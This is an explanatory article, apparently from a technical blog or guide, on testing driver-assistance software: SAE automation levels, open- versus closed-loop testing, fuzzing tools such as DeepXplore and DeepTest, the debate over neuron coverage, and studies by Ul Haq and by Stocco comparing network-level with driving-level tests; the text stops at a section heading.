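# Fuzzing Driver-Assistance Systems End to End: What It Finds That Tests of the Neural Network Alone Miss

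## Driver-assistance systems and the two levels of testing

A driver-assistance system (ADAS) helps steer, brake or accelerate a car while the driver stays responsible for it. Examples include adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows down behind slower traffic, and lane centring, which steers the car along the middle of its lane. Many of these systems use neural networks to interpret camera images, and engineers test them in two main ways. They can give the network labelled images and measure its errors, or connect the complete system to a simulated car in simulated traffic and see whether the car hits anything. Fuzzing, which automatically generates many test inputs to provoke failures, can supply the inputs for both.

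### Who is driving

The usual scale of driving automation has six levels and comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard better known as J3016. The examples below come from a chart in the organisation's magazine, SAE Update (2022).

| Level | Name | What the feature does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Warns, or helps for a moment | Automatic emergency braking |
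| 1 | Driver Assistance | Steers, or controls speed | Lane centring or adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Steers and controls speed | Both at the same time |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | Drives under limited conditions; a human takes over on request | Traffic-jam chauffeur |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | Drives under limited conditions; nobody has to take over | Local driverless taxi |
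| 5 | Full Driving Automation | Drives everywhere | As Level 4, without the limits |

Up to Level 2, the human is driving, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel. From Level 3, an automated driving system (ADS) does all the driving, but at Levels 3 and 4 it does so only within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for. A Level 2 system can hold the lane and the distance to the car in front, but the driver must still notice what happens on the road and respond to it, according to ANSI's *SAE Levels of Driving Automation*. Millions of vehicles have Level 2 systems, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a page from the US road-safety regulator with data to May 2026.

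J3016 assigns these roles according to the system's design, not the driver's behaviour, so a driver who has stopped watching the road still has the role of driver. This complicates testing because the driver is expected to brake when Level 2 software fails to, and a simulation without a driver cannot show whether a real one would have done so.

The terms a paper uses are a poor guide to whether its results concern driver assistance, because usage varies. J3016 excludes emergency braking from its classification because it acts only for a moment, and excludes warnings because they do none of the driving and don't change the driver's role. Yet SAE's chart lists both under Level 0. Researchers generally follow the chart. For example, *Detecting Multi-sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) counts Levels 0 to 2 as ADAS and Levels 3 to 5 as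 ADS. Others use "automated driving system" for nearly any system that steers. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) applies the term to networks that only steer, which looks much more like Level 1 on the SAE scale.

### From the camera to the brakes

Suppose a car is driving on a motorway with driver assistance on, and another car pulls into the lane 30 metres ahead, travelling 5 metres per second slower. If the first car doesn't brake, they will collide in six seconds.

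A driver-assistance system's camera records an image, and its radar records echoes from which software can work out distance and relative speed. Perception then turns this raw data into objects. A neural network takes the image and estimates, for example, that there is a vehicle 32 metres ahead, with a number for its confidence, while separate software groups the radar echoes into objects. The camera and radar estimates for the same car rarely agree exactly, and sensor fusion combines them. In the version of openpilot (an open-source driver-assistance system) that Zhong and colleagues studied, the result was a "lead", an estimate of the relative speed and position of the vehicle ahead, which fixed rules took from the radar or the camera.

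In high-level fusion, which is popular because it is simple, each sensor's software detects objects separately and the system merges the resulting lists. Low-level fusion merges the raw data before any detection, and mid-level fusion merges intermediate features such as colours and radar locations. Systems use several sensors because they fail in different circumstances. A camera can be useless in the dark, where a radar works normally, and a radar can miss a small moving object that a camera measures well.

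Planning uses the fused estimate to compute where the car should be over the next few seconds and how fast it should be moving. Control converts this plan into commands for steering, throttle and brakes. The car slows and the gap stops shrinking. Where the camera takes its next image depends on how hard the car braked.

An error at any of these stages passes to the stages after it. If fusion wrongly outputs an empty lane for one second, planning does not slow the car and the gap shrinks by five metres, even though planning and control both worked as intended. The perception network may also have been correct, if fusion discarded its output.

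The other way to build such a system is to train one network to map images directly to driving commands. NVIDIA's DAVE-2, the classic example, takes a picture of the road and outputs a steering angle, which it learns to do by imitating recordings of human drivers. An end-to-end network like this has no separate fusion stage that could discard a correct reading, but it also has no lead estimate that an engineer could inspect after a crash. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, surveyed 100 practitioners and researchers, most of them from research institutes, and found that 80% worked on modular systems and 20% on end-to-end ones. Researchers tended to call end-to-end networks simpler, while people who had to deploy them complained that their opacity made validation and debugging harder.

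### One part or the whole, open loop or closed

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) define model-level testing as testing the network by itself, on a fixed set of data not used to train it. They compare it to unit testing in ordinary software, where a programmer checks one function in isolation. The score is some measure of prediction error, such as the average difference between the network's steering angle and the human driver's. In system-level testing, the network runs in a real or simulated vehicle, and the tester judges what the vehicle does, counting it as a failure if the vehicle leaves the road or hits someone.

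Ul Haq and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, but call the two levels offline and online testing. In their definition, offline testing examines the network as a unit and in open loop, while online testing places it in an application environment and in closed loop. Each definition combines how much of the system is under test with whether the system's output affects its next input, as it does only in a closed loop. These two properties can vary independently.

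In a closed loop, small errors can accumulate because the network's steering affects the next image it receives. A car that points one degree away from its lane's direction at 20 metres per second drifts sideways by about 35 centimetres every second. After a little more than four seconds it is 1.5 metres from the centre, the distance at which Ul Haq and colleagues count the lane as lost. On a set of recorded images, a one-degree error barely changes the average, and the next image is as well centred as the last. In a closed loop, the next image shows the car slightly off centre. A good network steers back, and the error does no harm. A network with little training on off-centre views may do worse on each successive image, even though its open-loop score is the same.

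Engineers can also test a single component in a closed loop. For example, they can give a planner the true positions of all surrounding cars from the simulator and let it drive, which tests planning without perception. The steering networks of Ul Haq and colleagues are a borderline case, since each is both a single network and the whole system that steers the car.

Replay tests are harder to classify. comma.ai's *openpilot Documentation* mentions a "testing closet" in which ten of the company's devices continuously replay recorded routes through the latest openpilot software. Every module runs, so replay tests the whole software system and can expose a crashed process, a late message or a fusion step that drops a vehicle both sensors detected. But the recording is fixed, so the recorded car does not respond to the software's commands. If the human driver braked late and the software under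 test commands the brakes a second earlier, the gap in the recording keeps shrinking during that second as though nobody had braked. From the first disagreement onwards, the test shows what the software would do at each moment in situations another driver had created, but not whether its own driving would have ended in a collision.

Replay runs the assembled system in open loop, so it is neither model-level testing, which runs one network in open loop, nor system-level testing, which runs the assembled system in closed loop. It should have its own name, because "we ran the full stack on a million kilometres of data" sounds like system-level testing, although replay, like model-level testing, misses how the system's actions change its later inputs.

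Developers can partly close the loop on a recording by reconstructing the scene and rendering views the camera never recorded. Hugging Face's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* announces AlpaSim, a benchmark that measures how long a driving policy goes without an at-fault incident in reconstructed real scenes. Reconstruction has limits, though. For example, comma.ai's earlier simulator, which redrew recorded images from a shifted position, could represent only small departures from the recorded speed, according to the company's release post *openpilot 0.11* (2026).

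(A trap for readers of the literature: when Stocco and colleagues write of "closed-loop" tracks, they mean tracks closed to traffic.)

### What a simulator computes at each step

Most system-level testing happens in simulators because crashing real cars is expensive and dangerous. CARLA is the best-known open-source simulator, and PreScan is a commercial one. A run begins with a scenario, which is one specific traffic situation with a set road, weather and movements of other road users. Ul Haq and colleagues write a scenario as a list of 32 values describing the road, vehicles, weather and surroundings.

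The simulator then divides time into steps. If a run lasts T seconds and each step takes t seconds, there are T/t steps, rounded down. Thirty seconds at 20 steps per second makes 600. At every step the simulator

1. produces the sensor data for the present state of the world, drawing the image that a camera on the simulated car would take and, where the system needs it, computing radar or lidar (laser-scanner) readings;
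2. passes these data to the driving software and receives steering, throttle and brake commands in return;
3. feeds the commands into a model of the vehicle's dynamics, which gives the ego vehicle (the car under the software's control) its new speed and position;
4. moves the other vehicles and the pedestrians, and records where everything is.

The simulator then draws the next image from the car's new position. If the network only steers, its command is a single steering angle, but the cycle is the same.

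The record from the last step is useful because the simulator holds the true distance to the car ahead at every moment. A tester can compare that distance with the estimates from the camera, the radar and the fusion step, which road recordings seldom allow. The simulator and the driving software are usually separate programs, and random delays between them could change the outcome of an otherwise identical run, so Zhong and colleagues had to force them to run in lockstep.

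### Fuzzing, and what counts as an input

Fuzzing began with ordinary software in the late 1980s, when Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had students feed streams of random characters to standard Unix programs. A surprising share of the programs crashed or hung. Later "grey-box" fuzzers observe which parts of a program each input reaches, keep the inputs that reach something new, and vary those. A "black-box" fuzzer observes only the inputs and outputs. Both methods have been applied to driving, where the fuzzer can keep and vary the scenarios that came closest to a collision.

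Random characters are no use to a car, however, and a generated input can be several quite different things:

- **An altered image.** Tools such as DeepTest and DeepRoad take a picture of a road and add rain, fog or blur. The correct steering angle should hardly change, so a large change in the network's answer is suspicious. These are model-level tools, but nothing ties altered images to open loop: Stocco and colleagues corrupted the images while a simulated or miniature car was driving on them.
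- **Altered sensor data.** The fuzzer shifts radar returns, removes lidar points or delays a message, and the software has to cope with instruments that disagree.
- **A whole scenario.** The fuzzer chooses the road, the weather and the behaviour of the other vehicles, and the simulator produces all the sensor data from that.

Testers need rules about which scenarios are possible. Ul Haq and colleagues, for instance, limit speed to 20 km/h on steep curved roads, because testers learn nothing about the software from a car that leaves such a road at 100 km/h.

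A test that generates whole scenarios can still test only the network. The simulator can steer the car correctly and save each image with the right steering angle, and the network can then be tested on the saved images. Ul Haq and colleagues did this, which let them test the same network on the same scenarios in both open loop and closed loop.

### openpilot, Apollo and Autoware

Car makers rarely let outsiders experiment on their software, so academic work concentrates on a few open-source systems. The main one for driver assistance is comma.ai's openpilot, which runs on a small device that the owner connects to the electronics of an ordinary car. An older version of its documentation lists more than 250 supported models. openpilot provides adaptive cruise control, lane centring, and warnings of forward collision and lane departure, and it uses a second camera to monitor whether the driver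 is paying attention. Zhong and colleagues call it an industry-grade Level 2 system, although comma.ai describes it in the documentation as alpha-quality software for research purposes.

Openpilot has also changed a great deal. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan et al., 2025), a paper from comma.ai, rejects the hand-coded perception outputs and engineered driving rules that it describes as the norm in the field. Since 2021, comma.ai has shipped end-to-end models that do not use lane lines, although the release post *openpilot 0.10* still labelled end-to-end speed control "Experimental". By version 0.11, in 2026, the company had trained the driving policy entirely inside a simulator that was itself a neural network. The software still estimates lane lines and the lead car, mostly for display, but also uses the lead car as a fallback. A fault reported in 2022 in how openpilot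 handles lead cars may therefore be absent from the current code or take a different form.

Apollo, from the Chinese company Baidu, and Autoware, which an international foundation maintains, are modular automated driving systems. Researchers test them a lot, partly because their many modules offer many places to look for faults. How far the results apply to driver assistance depends on the failure. Both systems plan routes through junctions and past traffic lights, and a planner that misjudges a left turn across oncoming traffic has no equivalent in a system that only follows its lane. The sensors also differ. In a survey by Liao and colleagues that concentrates on Levels 3 to 5, 95% of respondents reported lidar in their systems, whereas the version of openpilot that Zhong and colleagues tested fused data from a camera and a radar. In a Level 4 vehicle nobody has the job of stepping in,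 so a collision in simulation is the system's failure, whereas in a Level 2 car the driver might have prevented the same collision in the last two seconds. Results transfer best for tasks that both kinds of system perform, such as following the car ahead or reacting when someone cuts in, provided that the code behind them is similar.

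## What a test of the network alone measures

A model-level test needs a network, a set of images and the right answer for each image. For a steering network, the answers are a human driver's steering angles. Udacity, an online school, ran a competition in 2016 for networks that predict steering angles, and researchers still use its recordings. A camera behind the windscreen took 20 images a second, and the car logged the steering angle for each one. Ul Haq and colleagues used the 5,614 images that Udacity had set aside for testing, which cover less than five minutes of driving, all in sunshine.

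The tester feeds these images to the network in order. For each image the network outputs a predicted angle p, and the tester compares it with the human driver's angle h. With n images, the mean absolute error is

MAE = (|p₁ − h₁| + |p₂ − h₂| + … + |pₙ − hₙ|) / n

The absolute values stop an error to the left from cancelling an error to the right. If the driver steered 2°, 2° and 0° and the network predicted 1°, 3° and 0°, the absolute errors are 1°, 1° and 0°, and the MAE is 0.67°.

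Udacity's steering angles run from −1 to 1. Ul Haq and colleagues took 1 to mean 25°, as an earlier paper had done, because they could not find the unit stated anywhere. With that conversion, the three networks they tested (Autumn, Komanda and Chauffeur) had mean absolute errors of 0.85°, 0.98° and 1.4°. Some of this error comes from the driver's unsteadiness. The recorded angle varies by up to about 3° on straight road, so a network that held the wheels perfectly straight there would still have an error.

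Many researchers also report the root mean square error, which squares the errors before averaging them and so gives large ones more weight. For Chauffeur, Ul Haq and colleagues got 0.092, while Udacity's website reported 0.058. They suspected that different versions of Python and its libraries caused the discrepancy.

### Finding failures without new labels

A recording contains only what happened during the drive, and collecting labelled images of fog or heavy rain would require more driving. Two tools from 2017, DeepXplore and DeepTest, instead generate new test images from existing ones.

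*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) took several networks trained for the same task and searched for images on which they disagreed. If two networks steer left and a third steers right, at least one of them is wrong, so this method can find errors without knowing the correct steering angle.

The search starts from an ordinary image on which the networks agree. The program picks one network at random, works out how each pixel would have to change to pull that network away from the others, changes the image a little in that direction, and repeats until the answers differ. For three networks that sort images into classes, with the third one picked, each step increases

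F₁(x) + F₂(x) − λ₁ · F₃(x) + λ₂ · f(x)

where x is the image and each F is a network's confidence in the original answer. The last term, f, is the output of some neuron that no test image has yet activated, and the two λ values set how much each goal counts. Pei and colleagues allowed only changes that a real camera might meet: a lighter or darker picture, a blocked rectangle, or small black specks like dirt on the lens.

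Pei and colleagues tried this on three versions of NVIDIA's DAVE-2 steering network. From 2,000 starting images, they found between 1,720 and 1,930 disagreements for each version. In their opening example, the network steers left on a picture of a bend and right, towards the guard rail, on a slightly darker copy. They describe this as a crash into the rail, but the error was a wrong steering output for one still image, and no car moved, even in simulation.

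The method needs at least two networks, and it misses any mistake they all make. Networks trained on the same recordings could easily share some mistakes.

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, needed only one network. They turned the expectation that rain or blur should hardly change the steering angle into a metamorphic relation, which is a rule about how a program's answers to two related inputs should compare. DeepTest can alter a picture in nine ways, including blur, brightness, small rotations, and Photoshop filters for rain and fog. Several slightly different angles are usually safe for any one image, so Tian and colleagues allowed a tolerance:

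(h − p′)² ≤ λ · MSE

Here p′ is the prediction for the altered image, h is the human driver's angle for the original image, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on the unaltered images. The tester chooses λ. Nobody has to label the altered image, but the rule still depends on the original label, h.

With λ at 5, DeepTest reported 6,339 errors in three networks from the Udacity competition. The researchers checked them by hand and judged 130 to be false alarms. The total depends heavily on λ. For rain alone, the count falls from 6,133 at λ = 1 to 63 at λ = 10. A single weakness could explain the 4,112 errors that came from one network, Rambo, in artificial fog, so the total is not a count of separate faults.

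The tolerance is also wide. Tian and colleagues give Chauffeur's mean squared error as 0.06, so at λ = 5 an answer can be wrong by √0.3 on Udacity's scale, or about 14°, and still pass. (Udacity's own figure for Chauffeur is almost the same number, 0.058, but as a root mean square error. If that is the right label, the tolerance is a little over 3°.)

Some of the alterations are doubtful tests of lane keeping. Shifting a picture sideways imitates the view from an off-centre car, and a good network should steer differently in response. Tian and colleagues recognised this problem for large rotations, and among the simple alterations they counted only those that left the average error close to its original value. But this filter also removes any alteration that the network consistently handles badly.

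### Neuron coverage

Both tools use neuron coverage, a measure that Pei and colleagues introduced, to guide the search towards new kinds of image. A neuron is one computing unit in a network and counts as active when its output exceeds a chosen threshold.

neuron coverage = neurons active for at least one test image / all neurons

Neuron coverage is modeled on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a set of tests runs. A tester learns almost nothing about a neural network from code coverage, because nearly every image runs every line. Pei and colleagues found that ten random images ran all the code of their driving networks but activated only 2.5% to 3.9% of the neurons.

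DeepTest works like a grey-box fuzzer, but it measures coverage of neurons instead of program branches. It applies random pairs of alterations to an image, keeps the result if coverage rises, and then alters it further. Starting from 100 images, Tian and colleagues raised neuron coverage of Chauffeur's image-processing part from 46% to 88%.

It is unclear whether higher coverage leads to more faults. Tian and colleagues supported the idea by correlating coverage with the steering angle, and got −0.10 for Chauffeur, −0.11 for Rambo and 0.78 for a third network, Epoch. The first two correlations are weak and have the opposite sign to the third. More importantly, a large steering angle isn't in itself an error, since sharp bends require one.

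Later work has mostly been critical of neuron coverage. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites an experiment in which 25 random inputs activated nearly every neuron, so coverage could barely distinguish a good test set from a poor one, though results like this depend on the network and the threshold. According to *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), the earlier searches probably found failures because they were designed to make networks fail, not because coverage was high.

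Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran the most direct test in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They modified two standard algorithms for fooling networks so that the altered images would also activate more neurons, and generated 2,095 test sets for eight networks, including two versions of DAVE-2. Of 64 results, only 2 showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and the number of defects found, while 33 showed a negative one. Test sets with higher coverage also tended to contain less natural images. They warn against making coverage the goal of test generation, though they don't call it useless. They counted an image as a defect if it fooled the network, so their result doesn't directly concern cars leaving the road.

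Two other studies reached similar conclusions. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared seven coverage measures with the number of faults found, in 210 configurations, and concluded that the measures are "not a good indicator of fault detection". *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a replication on image classifiers, found that tests built to raise coverage exposed fewer defects than tests that followed the network's gradients towards an error.

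Researchers have kept proposing replacements, and a 2025 survey, *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, lists more than a dozen. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) found that the older measures respond more to the number of test images than to their variety, and proposed measuring how widely the neurons' outputs spread. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) showed that this measure can fall when a tester adds tests. If two images give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100, and two more images with outputs of +5 and −5 lower it to 62.5. The original fix was to ignore tests that lower the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the order changed the result by up to 10.42%.

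On this evidence, neuron coverage roughly measures how much of a network the tests have exercised. Testers who want to find failures should search for them directly rather than try to increase coverage.

### One average error, three different drives

Even with better images, the score itself has limits, which a small calculation can show. Suppose a car with a wheelbase (the distance between its axles) of 2.7 m drives at 20 m/s along a straight road, so the correct steering angle is always zero. Its network outputs a steering angle 20 times a second.

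Now suppose the network always steers the front wheels 0.1° too far to the left. In the simplest geometric model of a car, the radius of its path is the wheelbase divided by the tangent of the wheel angle, which gives about 1,550 m. After x metres on a circle of radius R, the car has moved roughly x²/2R sideways, so it is 1.5 m off centre after about 68 m, or 3.4 seconds.

If the error has the same size but changes sign at every frame, the car turns left by 0.037° during one metre of travel and back again during the next. After the same 68 m, it is only about 2 cm to the left. An error that points left for the first half of the distance and right for the second half moves the car left by an amount between those of the other two cases.

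| Error in the wheel angle | Mean absolute error | Root mean square error | Mean error with sign | Sideways movement after 68 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1° left throughout | 0.1° | 0.1° | 0.1° left | 1.5 m |
| 0.1° left for 34 m, then 0.1° right for 34 m | 0.1° | 0.1° | 0° | 0.75 m |
| 0.1° left and right in turn, frame by frame | 0.1° | 0.1° | 0° | 0.02 m |

The example fixes the errors in advance, so it leaves out the network's own corrections. It also assumes that the wheels follow each command instantly.

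### What the average cannot show

The mean absolute error is a sum divided by a count, so reordering the errors doesn't change it. The same is true of the mean squared error. An average that keeps the signs would reveal the constant error, but it could not distinguish the second row of the table from the third. Chauffeur uses the order of the images, since it predicts each angle from the last 100, but its score still doesn't depend on the order of its errors.

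The score also leaves out how each output affects later inputs, so it doesn't measure how well a network corrects its own errors. Suppose the network with the constant 0.1° error also steers back by 0.1° for every 20 cm the car is off centre. The car settles 20 cm to the left and stays in its lane if the network also reacts sensibly to the car's heading, but weaves from side to side if the network ignores it. Both versions could get the same score on images from a well-centred car.

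The average error also doesn't reflect how much an error matters where it occurs, because every image has equal weight, whether the road is empty or there is a lorry in the next lane. In a test of 5,614 images, one second with an extra error of 2° adds 0.007° to the average, which was 0.85° for Autumn. At 20 m/s, the same error moves the car 1.5 m sideways in less than 0.8 seconds. A detection network's score has the same problem if it gives the same weight to a missed car 30 m ahead in the lane and a missed parked car across the road.

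Finally, the network's output passes through other software before it moves the car. If the control software averages the last ten steering commands, the frame-by-frame error in the table disappears, but the constant one remains. Other software can make an error worse. For example, a program may estimate the speed of the car ahead by comparing its distance in successive frames. If the frames are a twentieth of a second apart, a half-metre error in one frame becomes a speed error of 10 m/s unless the program smooths the result. In a system with several sensors, fusion can make up for a camera that misses a car, or discard a correct camera reading, as Zhong and colleagues found in openpilot.

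### What the test is good for

A model-level test is still worth running, and worth running first, because it is so fast. DeepXplore produced about one failing input per second on a laptop. Ul Haq and colleagues compared offline and online testing on about 700 scenarios, which took around 350 hours of simulation, or half an hour each.

A test of the network alone can also use real photographs, with glare and worn lane markings that a simulator only approximates. This advantage is smaller when rain is added to the photographs with a Photoshop filter.

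The main advantage of testing the network alone is that a failure points to the component at fault. The cause must lie in the network, its training data or the label, and more training may fix it. After a crash in a full simulation, engineers would first have to work out whether perception, fusion, planning or control had caused it. Tian and colleagues retrained Epoch with some of their artificial rain and fog images and tested it on the rest. Its mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain, and it did slightly better on the original images too. Since the same filters made the training and test images, this shows that Epoch learned to cope with the filters, and real fog may be different.

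## Experiments comparing network tests with closed-loop driving

Researchers can check whether an open-loop test predicts how a network will drive by running the network through the same scenarios in open and closed loop and counting how often the results agree. Ul Haq's team first did this in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), with two steering networks and 50 simulated scenarios. The two tests gave opposite results on 44% of the scenarios for one network and 34% for the other. The team's 2021 article added a third network and far more scenarios, and it is still the study that researchers challenge in later papers.

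### Simulated images and real ones

The three networks learned to steer from 33,808 real images in Udacity's recordings. Autumn first computes how each part of the image has moved since the last frame, and uses only the lower half of the image. Chauffeur also crops the image, but uses earlier frames as well. Komanda uses earlier frames too, but doesn't crop the image.

None of the networks had been trained on images from PreScan, the simulator that would supply the test scenarios, so its graphics might cause them to steer badly. Ul Haq and colleagues checked this first. They generated 100 sunny scenarios that resembled the Udacity drive and, for 92 of them, found a stretch of the real recording with nearly the same steering angles. They then compared each network's mean absolute error on the simulated images with its error on the matching real ones.

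The two errors differed by 0.7° on average for Autumn, 0.6° for Komanda and 2.0° for Chauffeur. Ul Haq and colleagues had decided to accept any difference up to 2.5°, and concluded that simulated images can be used in place of real ones.

That is hard to accept for Chauffeur. Its average error on Udacity's real test images was only 1.4°, and switching to simulated images changed its error by more than that. In every pair that exceeded the limit, it did worse on the simulated images, perhaps because it had overfitted to the texture of real ones. Some of Chauffeur's failures in PreScan may therefore be due to the simulated images.

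### Ninety scenarios, tested twice

For the main comparison, Ul Haq and colleagues chose 90 scenarios so that every pair of values from any two of the 32 scenario attributes appeared in at least one. The weather now included rain, snow and fog. For the open-loop test, the simulator's autopilot drove and supplied the images and the correct steering angles.

The closed-loop score is based on the car's maximum distance from the centre of the lane (MDCL) during the drive. Ul Haq and colleagues cap this distance at 1.5 m, the point at which they consider the car to have left the lane, and divide by 1.5 to get a score between 0 and 1. A drive passes if its score is below 0.7, which corresponds to about 1 m.

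A network passes the open-loop test if its mean absolute error is below 2.5°. Ul Haq and colleagues chose this limit to match the 1 m limit by calculating the steering error that would move a car travelling at 30 km/h 1 m sideways in 2.7 seconds, a cautious estimate of a driver's reaction time.

The match looks doubtful, because a steering error turns the wheels and makes the car follow a curve. With the 2.7 m wheelbase from the earlier example, front wheels held 2.5° off would carry the car about 4 m sideways over the 22.5 m it covers in 2.7 seconds. The car would end up 1 m to the side if it travelled in a straight line 2.5° away from the lane's direction. On a curve, a steering error of 0.6° would be enough for 1 m, and all three networks had a larger average error than that even on Udacity's own images. Ul Haq and colleagues report that halving the limit to 1.25° changed the counts but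 not the conclusion.

| Network | Passed both | Failed only in closed loop | Failed only in open loop | Failed both | Opposite verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 | 46% |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 | 63% |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 | 60% |

In 150 of the 270 comparisons, the network passed the test on saved images but then drove out of its lane or came close to doing so. It failed on saved images but passed the driving test in only two comparisons. Its average errors in those two were 2.6° and 2.7°, just over the limit, and both roads were so short that they ended before the car had drifted far enough to fail.

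Ul Haq and colleagues conclude that a large open-loop error always leads to a serious violation. Their data support a weaker claim. In 74 of the 76 comparisons where the network failed in open loop (97%), it also failed in closed loop, but the networks failed 83% of all closed-loop drives. An open-loop pass was even less informative. In the 194 comparisons where the network passed in open loop, it also passed in closed loop in 44 (23%), against 17% for all scenarios.

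Even if the tests put the limit in different places, their scores might still rank the scenarios in the same order of difficulty. A rank correlation measures this. It is 1 if the two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. For all three networks, it was between 0 and 0.5. The cap lowers the value somewhat because it gives the same score to every drive that went 1.5 m or more off centre.

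### Looking for conditions under which the tests agree

Because closed-loop runs are so slow, it would help to know where the open-loop verdict can be trusted. Ul Haq and colleagues searched for rules of the form "if the road is straight, the tests agree". There are more than 2³² combinations of attribute values, far too many to run. They therefore

1. used the 90 scenarios to pick out the attributes most closely linked to agreement, which left six for Autumn, four for Chauffeur and two for Komanda;
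2. ran more scenarios that combined the values of those attributes, and gave all the results to a rule-learning program;
3. kept running new scenarios for each rule until they knew its accuracy to within about 10 percentage points.

The last step mattered. The best rule for agreement was that Chauffeur's two tests agree on straight roads with pavement alongside. It looked 90% accurate at first and fell to 71% with more data. The other rules for agreement were right 55% to 61% of the time. (The 71% is itself uncertain by 10 points either way, so it isn't a proven ceiling.)

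Rules for disagreement did better. On curved roads, Autumn's network and closed-loop tests disagreed 95% of the time. Chauffeur's rule for curves instead predicted agreement, which occurred in 55% of cases, because Chauffeur steers so badly on curves that it often fails both tests. Komanda's only rule for agreement involved rain and the absence of buildings, which fits a network that uses the whole image.

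These contradictions suggest why no good rule turned up. The attributes describe the scene, but agreement depends on how a particular network reacts to it, and the three networks differ in design and in the parts of the image they use. Drives with the same attribute value can also differ greatly. A network's errors may cancel out on one curved road and add up on another. Even an accurate rule for agreement would be of limited use, because it would treat a scenario where both tests fail the same as one where both pass, and a tester who wants to skip a simulation needs to know that a pass can be trusted.

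Ul Haq and colleagues say open-loop testing should suffice for a network that only warns the driver. Its output doesn't move the car, so its errors cannot build up. A lane-departure warning is one example, at least until the driver reacts to it.

### A replication with a miniature car

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella objected to how Ul Haq's team calculated the open-loop error. In *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* (2023), they repeated the 2020 conference version of the experiment and came to nearly the opposite conclusion.

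The autopilot and the network drive differently, so their cameras record different images. When the network is about to leave the road, its camera shows the verge coming closer, a view the autopilot never recorded. The open-loop test therefore doesn't measure how the network steers in that situation. Because the test averages over the whole scenario, three seconds of bad driving can also go unnoticed in a minute of good driving.

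They used a Donkey Car, a radio-controlled model that steers itself from a camera, on an 11 m track printed on a mat, and a simulated copy of both. The car's top speed was 5 km/h. They retrained Autumn and Chauffeur on images from this track and made sure that both could drive laps without leaving it. (The networks share little more than their names with the earlier ones. Chauffeur, as Stocco and colleagues describe it, has no memory of past frames.)

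To produce failures, they corrupted the camera images during the drive with 18 effects such as noise, blur and fog. Every corrupted lap they used ended with the car off the track. For each one they

1. took the 63 images, or three seconds of driving, before the car left the track;
2. searched the training images from the same part of the track for the one that looked most like each of them;
3. used the human driver's steering angle for that training image as the correct answer, and calculated the average error over the three seconds.

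For comparison, they used laps without corruption, on which the car stayed on the track.

| Network and car | Failures missed in open loop | False alarms in open loop | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn, simulated | 2 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 94% |
| Chauffeur, simulated | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 100% |
| Autumn, physical | 2 of 18 | 4 of 18 | 83% |
| Chauffeur, physical | 0 of 18 | 5 of 18 | 86% |

(For the physical Chauffeur, one cell of the published table gives two missed failures, but the column totals and the text both give none.)

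Stocco and colleagues also scored the simulated drives in the original way, averaging over the whole lap and using labels from a separate drive. According to their table, the open-loop test then missed 11 of Autumn's 18 failures and 9 of Chauffeur's, but the percentages in their text work out to 18 and 8. The networks and crashes were the same under both scoring methods, so whichever figures are right, choosing different images and labels was enough to turn a poor open-loop test into a good one.

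Two of the nine false alarms show how good driving can count as a large error. In one, the human driver had come out of a bend too fast and had to correct, whereas the network steered straight ahead on a similar image. In the other, the network began to turn a few frames before the human had.

They also re-examined the comparison of simulated and real images. They had the original data for 31 of the 92 matched pairs. In 30 of those, Autumn's errors on simulated and real images were distributed very differently, although the averages were close. When they instead used a neural network to translate real images from the small track into the simulator's style, most of the differences became negligible. So the earlier check was right about the averages, but its paired images had little in common besides the steering angle.

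### Whether the two studies conflict

The two studies mostly don't conflict, because the researchers asked different questions. Ul Haq and colleagues asked whether a test on images collected beforehand can predict a failure. Stocco and colleagues asked whether a network that failed had been making large errors shortly before. Their method examines the three seconds before a crash, so a tester must first let the network drive until it crashes. The method is good for finding out why a drive failed, but it cannot replace the drive.

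Their conclusion that the results give "strong justification" for model-level testing therefore goes too far. Their cases were also easier to tell apart than Ul Haq's. They were either clean laps by networks that could already drive the track or laps with images so badly damaged that the car left the track. Ul Haq's scenarios were ordinary roads in varied weather, where good and bad drives could differ only slightly.

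The cause is disputed, however. Ul Haq and colleagues show a scenario in which the network's error was below 1° on every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 m off centre. They attribute this to small errors adding up. But they measured those errors on images from the autopilot's well-centred driving. Once the network was steering, it received different images, and its errors on those may have been much larger, so the example fits both explanations.

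One could decide between them by saving the images from each failed drive, using PreScan's road geometry to calculate the right steering angle for each of the car's actual positions, and checking whether the network's errors stayed small until the end. Neither study did this. Older evidence suggests that off-centre images matter. In a CARLA simulator experiment that Ul Haq and colleagues describe, Codevilla and colleagues (2018) also found only a weak correlation between open-loop error and driving quality. The correlation improved when they added images from cameras turned 30° to the left and right to the test set.

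### Thirty-two ways to spoil an image

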